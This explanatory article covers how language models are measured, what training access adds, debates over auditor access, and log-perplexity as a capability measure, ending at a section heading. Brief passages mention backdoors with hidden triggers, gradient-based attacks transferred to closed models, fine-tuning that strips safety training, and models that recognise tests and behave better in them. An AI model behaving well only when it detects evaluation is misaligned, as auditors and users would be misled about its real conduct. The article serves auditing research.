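# Measuring trained language models with access to their training

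## What measuring a language model means and what training access adds

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Measurements of a model help developers decide whether to release it, and help customers and governments decide how far to rely on it. Examples include the share of exam questions it answers correctly and the amount of its training text it can recite. Some measurements require only an account and a list of questions, but others require material that usually only the developer has, such as the training text or the means to train the model again.

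Metrology, the science of measurement, has long-established terms for what can go wrong in measuring a quantity and reporting a number for it. Researchers have begun to apply those terms to language models. Knowing how a model is made helps explain what access to its training adds.

### How a developer makes a language model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and a network whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) have random values. The training program takes a batch of text, checks what probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that those tokens become more probable. Then it takes the next batch. The number that falls as this goes on is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

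L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier tokens).

With natural logarithms, a model that gives every actual token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69, and one that gives each a probability of one tenth has 2.30. Lower log-perplexity is better. This stage produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Next, the developer post-trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token procedure, until the model answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, or a second model trained on human preferences. The training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A recorded attempt is called a rollout,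 and a long reinforcement-learning stage produces many of them.

During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a working model that anyone with a copy can test. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models.

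Developers typically release one final model through a chat page or a programming interface. Some also publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". The training data, logs, rollouts and earlier checkpoints normally stay with the developer.

### One test score in the terms of metrology

The standard vocabulary of metrology defines the measurand as the quantity someone intends to measure, which may differ from the quantity the instrument measures (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2012). In one of its examples, an engineer wants a steel rod's length at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C, so she has to correct the reading.

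Test scores have the same gap. Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 mathematics questions correctly, which is 70%. If the measurand is the share of those 500 questions it got right on that occasion, the answer is 70%, with no uncertainty. But a buyer wants the share the model would get right among all questions of that kind, and a researcher comparing two training methods wants the score each method tends to produce, of which this model is only one sample. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) complain in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations come without a precise statement of what was measured, let alone of whether the measurement is valid.

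The instrument in this example includes the questions, the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts allowed, the settings for sampling tokens, and the rule for marking an answer right. A tester who changes any of these has a different instrument and may get a different number.

Take the buyer's measurand, and assume that the 500 questions are a random draw from a large pool. Each answer counts as 1 or 0. If the true share of correct answers is p, a single answer has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

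√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

Two standard errors either side of 70% give a range of roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, or 2,000. If a second model scores 73% on a separate set of 500, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so this is little evidence that the second model is better. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference. JCGM says that a measurement result generally consists of a value and its uncertainty, but Keller and colleagues point out that some presentations of benchmark results leave the uncertainty out. A score also needs a baseline. AIMS, a Stanford community that works on methods for measuring AI, asks what a score of 87% should be compared with. On four-option multiple choice,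 for instance, blind guessing scores 25% on average.

The 2-point error accounts for one thing only, the luck of the draw in choosing questions. It is silent on at least three others.

The tester used one wording of the prompt, and another might have produced a score of 66% or 73%. Keller and colleagues list as an open question how sensitive benchmark results are to such choices. Anyone who can query the model can at least estimate the effect of wording by trying many prompts.

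The training run is another source of error, and it matters to a researcher comparing methods. Suppose the scores of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points. The error for the method is then √(3² + 2.05²), or about 3.6 points. A longer test shrinks only the second term, so even unlimited questions would leave an error of 3 points. Estimating the first term requires training several models.

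The last is whether the training data included any of the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions were in the training data and the model got all 100 right. That leaves 250 correct answers out of the other 400, or 62.5%. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the reported score of 70% is 7.5 points too high, which is between three and four times the standard error.

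Metrologists would sort these errors into problems of precision and problems of bias. Precision is how close repeated measurements are to one another, and it depends on the choice of questions, wordings and seeds. Bias is a steady departure from the true value. Contamination causes bias, since a tester can put the same 500 questions to the model every day for a month and get close to 70% each time, with every score inflated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, in discussing laboratory instruments, that repetition can reduce random error but not systematic bias. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) gives an example from AI testing, where evaluators often use one language model to judge another's answers. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will do so consistently, so the usual reliability checks, which look for disagreement between repeated measurements,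 can miss the fault.

The standard remedy for bias is calibration, which means checking a measuring method against cases whose true value is already known. Traceability extends this into an unbroken chain of checks. A shop checks its scale against test weights, a laboratory checked those weights against better ones, and so on up to a recognised standard, with an uncertainty attached at each step. Language-model testing has few such standards. No institute, for example, keeps a standard of mathematical ability against which test makers could check their questions. Calibration on a smaller scale is possible, but it usually requires training a model. To find out whether a contamination detector works, for example, a researcher can train a model on a known set of test questions and see whether the detector finds them. A model built to have a known property is a reference model, which research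 papers often call a "model organism".

Machine-learning papers also use "calibration" in an unrelated sense. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it to mean the match between a model's confidence and its correctness. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. "Confidence calibration" is a clearer name for this property. One can measure it in a model, whereas metrological calibration is something one does to a measuring method.

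### Where "model metrology" comes from

People have been discussing metrology for AI for a few years. By April 2023 NIST was running a bi-weekly series of talks on measurement and evaluation, the *AI Metrology Colloquia Series* (2023). The phrase "model metrology" came a year later in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which called for a new discipline that would study how to generate tests that predict a model's performance in use.

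Saxon and colleagues start their argument with the history of optics. Galileo built one of the first telescopes in 1609 and found that it magnified small, nearby objects when turned around. For centuries, the scientists who used such instruments also built them. Eventually the work required more skill at shaping glass than they had, and by the twentieth century specialist firms made the microscopes and large teams built the telescopes. Saxon and colleagues compare language-model evaluation to optics in the early seventeenth century, because the community that studies and builds the models also builds the tests.

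The paper attributes this to incentives more than to skill. An academic who builds a benchmark gains from citations, and a company gains from showing that its newest product beats the others. A carefully scoped test is much harder to make than a fashionable one that will soon be obsolete, and in the short run it brings no greater reward. Meanwhile, fixed question sets leak into the training data of later models, and scores approach the maximum without showing much about how the models will behave in use. The paper's central example is Air Canada, which had to honour a bereavement discount it did not offer because its customer-service chatbot had promised it to a traveller. The chatbot presumably ran on a GPT model, and GPT-3.5's near-record scores on general benchmarks at the time did not predict the failure. A test based on the airline's own rules might have predicted it. The new profession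 would supply tests of that kind, which are narrow, freshly generated and easy for a customer to run.

One weakness of the comparison with microscopes is that an independent tester of a closed language model can examine only what the developer exposes, whereas an independent instrument-maker could examine the same pond water as everyone else. Contamination, one of the main faults the paper describes, is very hard to confirm or rule out without the training data. Separating the people who build tests from the people who build models does not by itself give the test-builders anything more to examine.

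More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), has a short section on metrology. It describes current ways of assessing AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, and as often weak on validity, of which it distinguishes several kinds. A test has internal validity if its score reflects ability rather than some artefact of test-taking, external validity if the result carries over to real use, and construct validity if it captures the abstract thing it claims to measure, such as deception. The practical argument for better measurement is that a developer that can measure a dangerous capability only roughly has to stop well short of the dangerous level, and could come closer with the same assurance if it measured more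 precisely.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a formal account of when a number can represent a property of an AI system at all. The idea comes from the representational theory of measurement, which treats measuring as a mapping from relations in the world to relations between numbers. If system A is at least as capable as system B, then A's number must be at least as large as B's. Such a mapping can exist only if the systems can be put in a consistent order. If A beats B on most mathematics tests, B beats C and C beats A, no single number for "mathematical ability" can match all three results. Even when there is a consistent order, the numbers may represent only that order. JCGM gives the Richter scale and Rockwell hardness as examples of ordinal quantities, whose differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Accuracy on a defined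 pool of questions is a proportion, so arithmetic on it is sound, but a model with twice the accuracy does not necessarily have twice the ability.

Perrier also lists reasons why AI systems are hard to measure. They have many loosely defined attributes, they change with further training, their performance depends heavily on context, and most of their interesting properties can be observed only indirectly. The paper outlines a programme and contains no worked measurements. Truong and Koyejo go further in a textbook that treats evaluation as inference, which means estimating a hidden property from observed answers. Much of the book's mathematics comes from educational testing.

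NIST's *Metrology Center* is an online catalogue of metrics and test methods, from statistics of agreement between annotators to the share of prompts a model complies with. Anyone may submit an entry, and a listing is not an endorsement. The catalogue uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where readers may expect "AI". NIST adopted the term in response to an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to its *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* page. In metrology, "SI" also stands for the International System of Units. The word "metrology" therefore covers a proposed profession, a proposed theory and a public catalogue. The developer's side of the subject, measurement that draws on the training itself, has no settled definition.

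### Levels of access

What a tester can measure depends on what they can access. The most widely useful terms for this access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which defines the following levels.

With black-box access, someone can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to provoke harmful answers.

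Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to tokens or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. The amount of access varies widely. The form closest to white-box access, which the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, lets the tester run any process on the model through the developer's systems but not copy the weights.

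White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result), along with the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data.

Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer made and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training settings, training data and internal test results. It ranges from a short public summary to complete records.

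A thorough audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access, because neither includes the other. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. An auditor with only outside-the-box access has no model on which to run even a test set.

### The four parts of training access

Different quantities depend on different parts of the access to training, so it is useful to divide that access more finely for measurement. Casper and colleagues include data and documentation among their examples of outside-the-box information. Several quantities also depend on saved checkpoints and the ability to train again, which are not among those examples.

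Training records are what the developer logged during the run: the loss at each step, the settings, the order of the data, the results of internal tests, and the rollouts from reinforcement learning with their scores. They show what happened in that particular run, but only where the developer kept a record.

Checkpoints partly make up for that. A researcher who thinks of a new test today can run it on a copy of the model saved months ago, or on a series of copies to find when a behaviour appeared.

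A tester with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, count how often a passage occurs, or pick out documents and check whether the model can recite them.

The ability to repeat or alter the training is the only one of the four that permits a controlled experiment. A developer can repeat the same recipe with new seeds to see how much the results vary, or retrain without one source of data and compare the results. The developer can also train the reference models that calibration requires.

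An outsider can gain any of these by agreement with the developer, as an evaluator embedded in the company might, and an employee may lack most of them. Having the weights does not provide any of them. Suppose a university group downloads an open-weight model and wants to understand its 70% score on the mathematics test. The group has white-box access, so it can rerun the test with a hundred prompts, compute the model's log-perplexity on any text, examine its activations and fine-tune it. But the weights do not include a list of the training documents, so the group cannot look up whether the test questions were among them. It also cannot test the model as it was before reinforcement learning, unless the developer has published that version too. Fine-tuning starts from the finished model, so it cannot show what the model would have been like if the developer had left something out of training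 or used another seed. To test that, the group would need the data, the recipe and a great deal of computing power.

The table gives, for eleven quantities, the least access that a direct measurement needs.

| Quantity | How one measures it | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Put questions to the model and count correct answers | Black-box |
| Sensitivity to prompts | Repeat the test with many wordings and compare scores | Black-box |
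| Confidence calibration | Compare the confidence the model states with how often it is right | Black-box |
| Log-perplexity on a chosen text | Average the negative log-probability of each actual token | Grey-box, with token probabilities |
| Information present in activations | Read the model's internal numbers while it processes text | De facto white-box |
| Performance after further training | Fine-tune the model on a task, then test it | De facto white-box |
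| Contamination of a test | Search the training text for the questions and answers | Training data |
| Memorisation of training text | Give the model the opening of a training document and check whether it continues word for word | Training data, plus black-box |
| Growth of a skill during pretraining | Run one test on a series of saved copies | Checkpoints |
| Behaviour over reinforcement learning | Read the saved rollouts, or test copies from that stage | Training records or checkpoints |
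| Variation between training runs | Train several models that differ only in their seeds and compare them | Ability to train again |

The word "direct" matters because an outsider can often estimate a quantity in the lower rows indirectly. For example, if a model recites a famous speech word for word, the speech was almost certainly in its training data, whatever the developer discloses. Such estimates rely on assumptions that someone with the data would not need, and they may give only a lower bound.

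The last row is hard for developers too, because repeating a training run costs about as much as the first run. A company will seldom train its largest model five more times to learn how much the seed matters. It can run the experiment on much smaller models instead and assume that the result carries over. Even the developer may therefore have the records, checkpoints and data for only one run at the largest scale.

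## Three views on who should measure and with what access

Researchers who agree about what each level of access allows can still disagree about who should do the measuring. Some would test finished systems from outside, on tasks close to real use. Others want measurements from within training, because their questions are about training itself. People who work on auditing often want outsiders to have much of the access developers have. These views overlap, and people who hold one usually accept some of the others' points.

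### Test the finished system from outside

An airline that puts a chatbot on its website needs to know whether the chatbot will follow the airline's rules, and has little use for a score that is supposed to measure reasoning in general. Saxon and colleagues build their case around customers like this one, and want tests to be constrained, dynamic and plug-and-play. A constrained test covers a concrete task for which an expert can state the limits of acceptable behaviour. A dynamic test uses a program to generate fresh cases each time, since a model can memorise a fixed set. Customers can run a plug-and-play test on their own model with their own rules, without paying for a one-off study or for people to grade the answers.

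They sketch such a test for cases like Air Canada's bereavement discount. The airline writes down its rules. A second language model then plays difficult customers, such as a child playing a prank, a client who struggles with technology, someone trying to trick the chatbot into a large discount, and a frightened traveller stranded at an airport. A program checks each conversation against the rules. Nobody has to think of every situation in advance, because the second model comes up with them and the expert has already defined what counts as a failure.

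The checking step is harder than it sounds because the program has to recognise a promise in whatever words the chatbot uses. The obvious tool for that is another language model, but Saxon and colleagues distrust language models as judges. Checking becomes easy if the chatbot has to enter every discount in a booking system. Saxon and colleagues also expect dynamic tests to become outdated, since developers can exploit quirks of the model that generates the cases, so someone has to keep renewing the tests. They accept a loss of generality too, since a chatbot that passes the airline's test may still be useless to a hospital.

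This plan requires only the ability to send prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), covers a far wider range of tasks but makes the same choice about access. It defines a language model as a black box that takes a prompt and some settings and returns text and the log probabilities of the tokens. Casper and colleagues would call this grey-box access because it includes the probabilities. HELM assumes nothing about the training data, the activations or how the model was built.

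HELM treated a language model as a system that takes in text and puts out text, because this was the access researchers had through companies' programming interfaces. The definition would also fit models that search the web or learn from human preferences, which was the second reason for choosing it. HELM could therefore run the same tests on 30 models from 12 organisations, although only 10 of the models were open. A project that required access to training data would have had to leave out most of them. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and afterwards the figure was 96%.

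Liang and colleagues acknowledged that this choice left them with only a limited understanding of how far contamination had affected the scores. They could better examine the effect of question format. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, the model OPT scored 79.1% when each possible answer had its own prompt and 30.2% when all the answers appeared together after five worked examples. An outside tester can discover a problem like that by running the test both ways.

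*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a more general argument for outside testing. It considers four things a developer might show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its learned weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model determines how the system behaves. The same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. The same procedure can also produce many models. An auditor who has read every training document therefore still has to run the system, and Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the least any auditor should have.

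Black-box testing has other advantages in their account. It reveals little about trade secrets. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output, so a regulator can write one procedure and keep using it when developers change their designs. Auditors can run the test before a model is released, and on situations that have not yet come up. Software is also easier to test than people. To test a company's human recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them all and hand them applications, and they might hide their real preferences. An auditor can have a hiring program score thousands of applications without either problem.

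Cen and Alur go further and say that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This holds if the auditor tests the version people use and the system treats an input the same way whether or not it is being tested. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program that scores application forms, but less safe for a language model, which may detect from a prompt's wording that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

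Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which helps to show when black-box evidence is enough. They write a legal requirement as a function g of the system f, so that f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. If the law allows the selection rates of two groups of job applicants to differ by at most η, then

g(f) = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − η.

An auditor can estimate both rates from queries alone. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools using rates of this kind, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for stronger access there. But a test also needs a starting presumption about whether the company complies. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company benefits from handing over as little as possible, because a lack of evidence leaves that presumption in place. Presuming non-compliance instead gives the company a reason to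 open its records.

Failing to find a violation also does not show that there is none. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from real use and sees no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can rule out rates above that with 95% confidence. A service that handles a million such prompts a day could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers daily, and the calculation does not apply to prompts unlike those in the sample.

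Cen and Alur think black-box access is not always sufficient. It cannot show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and courts often care about both.

### Measure inside training

Saxon and colleagues argue that a perfect exam score does not prove an abstract ability such as intelligence, since a diligent scholar and an answer key would both score 100%. The example also supports looking at training, because the scholar and the answer key differ in how they came to have the answers.

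Someone who favours outside testing has a good reply: the tester can set new questions, many of which the scholar will be able to answer but which the key doesn't cover. Dynamic tests do this, and they work well for finding out what a model can do today. They don't show how much of the original 100% came from memory. To be certain that the questions are new to the model, the tester also has to know what the model was trained on.

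Prompting a model cannot always reveal how often a document appeared in its training data. Two models could, in principle, give identical probabilities for every possible prompt even though one was trained on a certain news article forty times and the other only once, along with many other reports of the same event. No one could tell them apart by prompting, but anyone with the training data could count how often the article appeared for each model. Real models are unlikely to match so perfectly, and outsiders can often make a good estimate from their outputs.

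The same holds for questions about what a model would have been like if its developer had trained it differently. These questions require distinguishing measurements that need one training run from those that need at least two.

A(D, s) denotes the model that a training procedure A produces from data D with seed s. A quantity read from one run is a fact about that run's history that someone can work out from its checkpoints, data and logs. Examples are the step at which the model first got half of a set of sums right, the number of times a test question appears in the data, and the rollouts that earned the highest scores during reinforcement learning.

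Now suppose a developer wants to know how much a collection of mathematics textbooks added to a model's score of 70%. Let D′ be the training data without the textbooks, and M(x) the test score of model x. The quantity is

M(A(D, s)) − M(A(D′, s)).

The existing run supplies only the first term. The second is the score of a model that someone would still have to train. The logs may show that the score rose just after the textbooks entered the training data, which would suggest that they helped, but the model was also training on more of everything else at the time. Measuring variation between seeds also requires more runs.

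Two runs may not be enough either. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, and the developer trains one model with the textbooks and one without, using independent seeds, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A gap of 5 points could easily be luck. Training four models of each kind lowers the standard error to about 2.1 points but requires eight runs.

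Developers are in the best position to make such measurements. They already track log-perplexity throughout a run, and OpenAI has argued for it as a measure of capability. Outsiders have had to wait for organisations willing to publish more than a finished model. An early example is the Pythia suite from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (2023) listed four things a suite of models would need for scientific work, which no earlier suite had combined: public training data, saved checkpoints, the same order of data for every model, and consistent design across sizes.

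The order of the data shows exactly what the model had been trained on at each checkpoint. A researcher can take a checkpoint from halfway through training and compare passages the model has already been trained on with passages still to come. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of which texts models memorise, used Pythia for this reason. Among the alternatives, Cerebras-GPT had no partly trained checkpoints, some of the BLOOM models had only three, and the GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different data from one another. Even with everything public, the cost of the experiments limited most of them to seven checkpoints, spaced evenly from 23 million to 146 million training sequences.

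More recent work covers more models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order in which abilities appear, using about 20 checkpoints from each of several models, all from at most the first trillion tokens of training. Two of the models, Crystal and Amber, come from the same project but were trained on very different text, with more computer code in Crystal's and more ordinary language in Amber's. Comparing them can substitute for a second run and takes less compute, but with only one run of each, any difference between them could come from the seed or from something else in their training recipes.

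Pythia consists of base models, so it can't be used to study later training, but newer releases can. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, came with all its intermediate checkpoints and the final model from each stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model with checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning, along with the training code, settings and data mixtures. The model has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. A university could plausibly repeat parts of its training, though results from a model of this size may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

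Anyone who wants these measurements for a leading commercial model has to get them from the company that made it, and that company gains from a flattering result.

### Give outsiders the developer's access

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had consisted mainly of sending prompts. They argue that this misses too much, because a language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Testers can easily overlook a backdoor, for instance, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

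Gradients show which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, so the search for harmful inputs depends less on guesswork. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this technique, even though the attackers had no access to either model's gradients. They developed the attacks on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones, so outside testing of closed models already relied on white-box access to other models.

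A black-box tester also sees only the whole product. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a separate filter. The difference matters because these protections fail in different ways. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training. An auditor who can switch off the filters and fine-tune the model can find out how much protection remains.

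Casper and colleagues use the example of testing whether a model is free of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An outside tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but can try only so many conversations. Casper and colleagues consider it stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics if no classifier can tell from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to. This evidence is only as strong as the classifiers, since poor ones might miss information that the model does use, and the paper describes such methods as imperfect.

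Information about training also helps auditors find problems. Because some widely used training datasets were open, researchers could search them and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had missed. Records of a developer's own tests let auditors concentrate on what the developer did not check. The training objective can also point to problems. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

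Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more weight on incentives. The company that decides whether a model is safe to release also wants to release it soon. They compare relying on the company's word to letting it check its own homework. They do not think publishing more information would solve this, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose independent auditors who see confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

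They also give a reason to doubt that querying a system is enough to establish how it behaves in use. A developer may have many versions of a model at once, including early checkpoints, research models, partner previews and internal tools with wider permissions, and the auditor may test the best-behaved one. Even if the auditor tests the right version, the developer can later change the filters, the instructions given to the model or the tools it may use. A black-box test is therefore evidence about the version the auditor received, as it was configured that day.

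Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for such audits. For each level, the table lists the material from training that auditors would see, what the auditors could still miss, and a cost estimate that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors see of the training | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several checkpoints or variants, through prompts; the company's own statements about its training | Undisclosed training runs; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
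| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs; parts of the training data | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | The training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure; inspection of data and weights | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

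In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. If significant investment began soon, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027.

Their long list of the kinds of access a company might grant runs from board minutes to fine-tuning and checkpoint histories. It does not include retraining a model from scratch, although they say the list is incomplete. An auditor with everything on the list could check most quantities measurable from one run. For anything that needs a second run, the auditor would have to ask the developer to do the training or accept the developer's figure.

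The main objection to access is that it creates its own dangers. Cen and Alur point out that the more an auditor can see of a system, the closer they come to being able to rebuild it, and that audits tailored to each model's details are hard to scale. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

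Supporters of auditor access cite precedents to answer the worry about leaks. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. A company's employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since rival developers regularly try to hire them. Developers that give auditors confidential access usually do so under private contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

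### Facts that would favour one view or another

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much secrecy a company deserves, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

Cen and Alur are right that queries give direct evidence about the system if models behave in tests as they do with ordinary users. Outside testing is then the easiest way to learn what the system will do. But if models often recognise tests and behave better in them, a tester who sees only the answers will record good behaviour that may not continue in ordinary use. Activations and training rollouts would then be worth obtaining, which is a reason to give auditors access to them. That access is less useful if the methods that rely on it give wrong results on reference models, whose properties researchers already know.

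A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the prompts did not bring the ability out. Black-box testers can set a trustworthy upper limit on its abilities only if careful prompting is enough to tell these cases apart. If fine-tuning regularly brings out skills that prompting missed, someone with access to the weights has to do the test.

The case for access to training data depends on how well outsiders can detect memorised answers. If a method could reliably identify them from a model's outputs, searching the data would matter much less, and the case for testing from outside would be stronger. If such methods often fail, only people with the data can say how far to trust a score on a published test.

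Measurements taken during training need to predict something users care about to be useful. If log-perplexity or results from early checkpoints forecast how well the finished product does its job, developers can learn a great deal before release, and customers have a reason to ask for those figures. If the forecasts are poor, a customer such as an airline is better off running its own test. Who can measure what caused a behaviour depends on whether results from small open models hold for the largest ones. If they do, universities can do much of this work on models like Pythia and Olmo without anyone's permission. If they don't, only the companies can do it, and outsiders will need access to the training or will have to trust the companies' results.

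How far to trust the companies is also partly a factual question. Auditors can rerun a developer's tests and compare the results. If they keep getting the same numbers, a published method and an occasional check may be enough. If the results often differ, that would favour the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Even an honest developer can be wrong, because training a model to improve a particular score may raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. If that happens often, the most trustworthy tests will be those the developer has never seen, which outside testers are well placed to write.

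## Whether prediction error in pretraining measures capability

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its log-perplexity, so a developer can track this measure throughout a run without designing a separate test. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers publish it, use it to compare models, and agree not to lower it below certain levels until safety methods improve. The proposal makes sense only if a model that predicts text better can also do more. The evidence for this is fairly good among models trained the same way, and much weaker among models that differ in their data or later training.

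### How to compute log-perplexity, and who can

Log-perplexity, L, is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. Suppose the text is a fragment of a computer program, "for i in range", and the model gives its four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Then

L = (1.61 + 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.73.

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The first token contributes more than half of the total because the model gave it a low probability. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.07, so the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

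Prediction is closely related to compression. A program can use a model's probabilities to compress a text, storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Likely tokens take fewer bits than surprising ones, so the better predictor produces the smaller file.

Prediction error is easy to calculate, but the calculation requires three things that an outsider usually lacks. The first is the base model. Companies mostly sell post-trained models, and post-training moves probability towards answers that the graders liked, which changes how well the model predicts ordinary text. The second is the probability of every actual token, and many programming interfaces return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens or for none. The third is text that was not in the training data, because contamination would lower the measured error. A tester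 with an open-weight base model can meet all three requirements by using text that people wrote after the developer released it.

### OpenAI's figures and its proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity (L) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase, which the company holds out of training. Pachocki links several values of L to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The second column of the table converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−L), assuming natural logarithms.

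| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Future models | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

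He also associates levels below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity. These small differences add up over a long text. Over 100 tokens of average difficulty, a model at 0.91 gives the actual text a probability of e^(−91), and one at 0.76 gives it e^(−76), which is about three million times higher. This doesn't make the second model three million times as capable, since few tasks require reproducing a text exactly, but it shows how a modest change in the average could matter for work in which many steps have to go right.

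Pachocki prefers log-perplexity to task scores mainly because it stays informative for longer. Tests from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, and most modern tests would have been useless on GPT-2. He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining itself, perhaps dramatically and as soon as 2027. A measure of the resulting base models would still work no matter how much of the research AI had done.

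He therefore proposes common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit to stopping at a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to current tools for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to become less effective at the 0.68–0.70 level, and models to become better at recognising tests. PYMNTS, a business news site, pointed out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

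The post lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different evaluation text and different training data, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- Predicting the next token is not a task that anyone cares about for its own sake.
- Log-perplexity misses improvements outside pretraining. Written reasoning makes models much more capable without improving this number at all.
- No one knows the floor. Even a perfect predictor could not guess every token, and as models approach the limit, a small improvement may mean more than a large one did earlier.

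Without a known floor, the best possible score, the published figures don't show how much of the avoidable error was removed. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code would have removed 48% of it if the floor were 0.60, but only 25% if the floor were 0.30.

### Three flat years and a steep one

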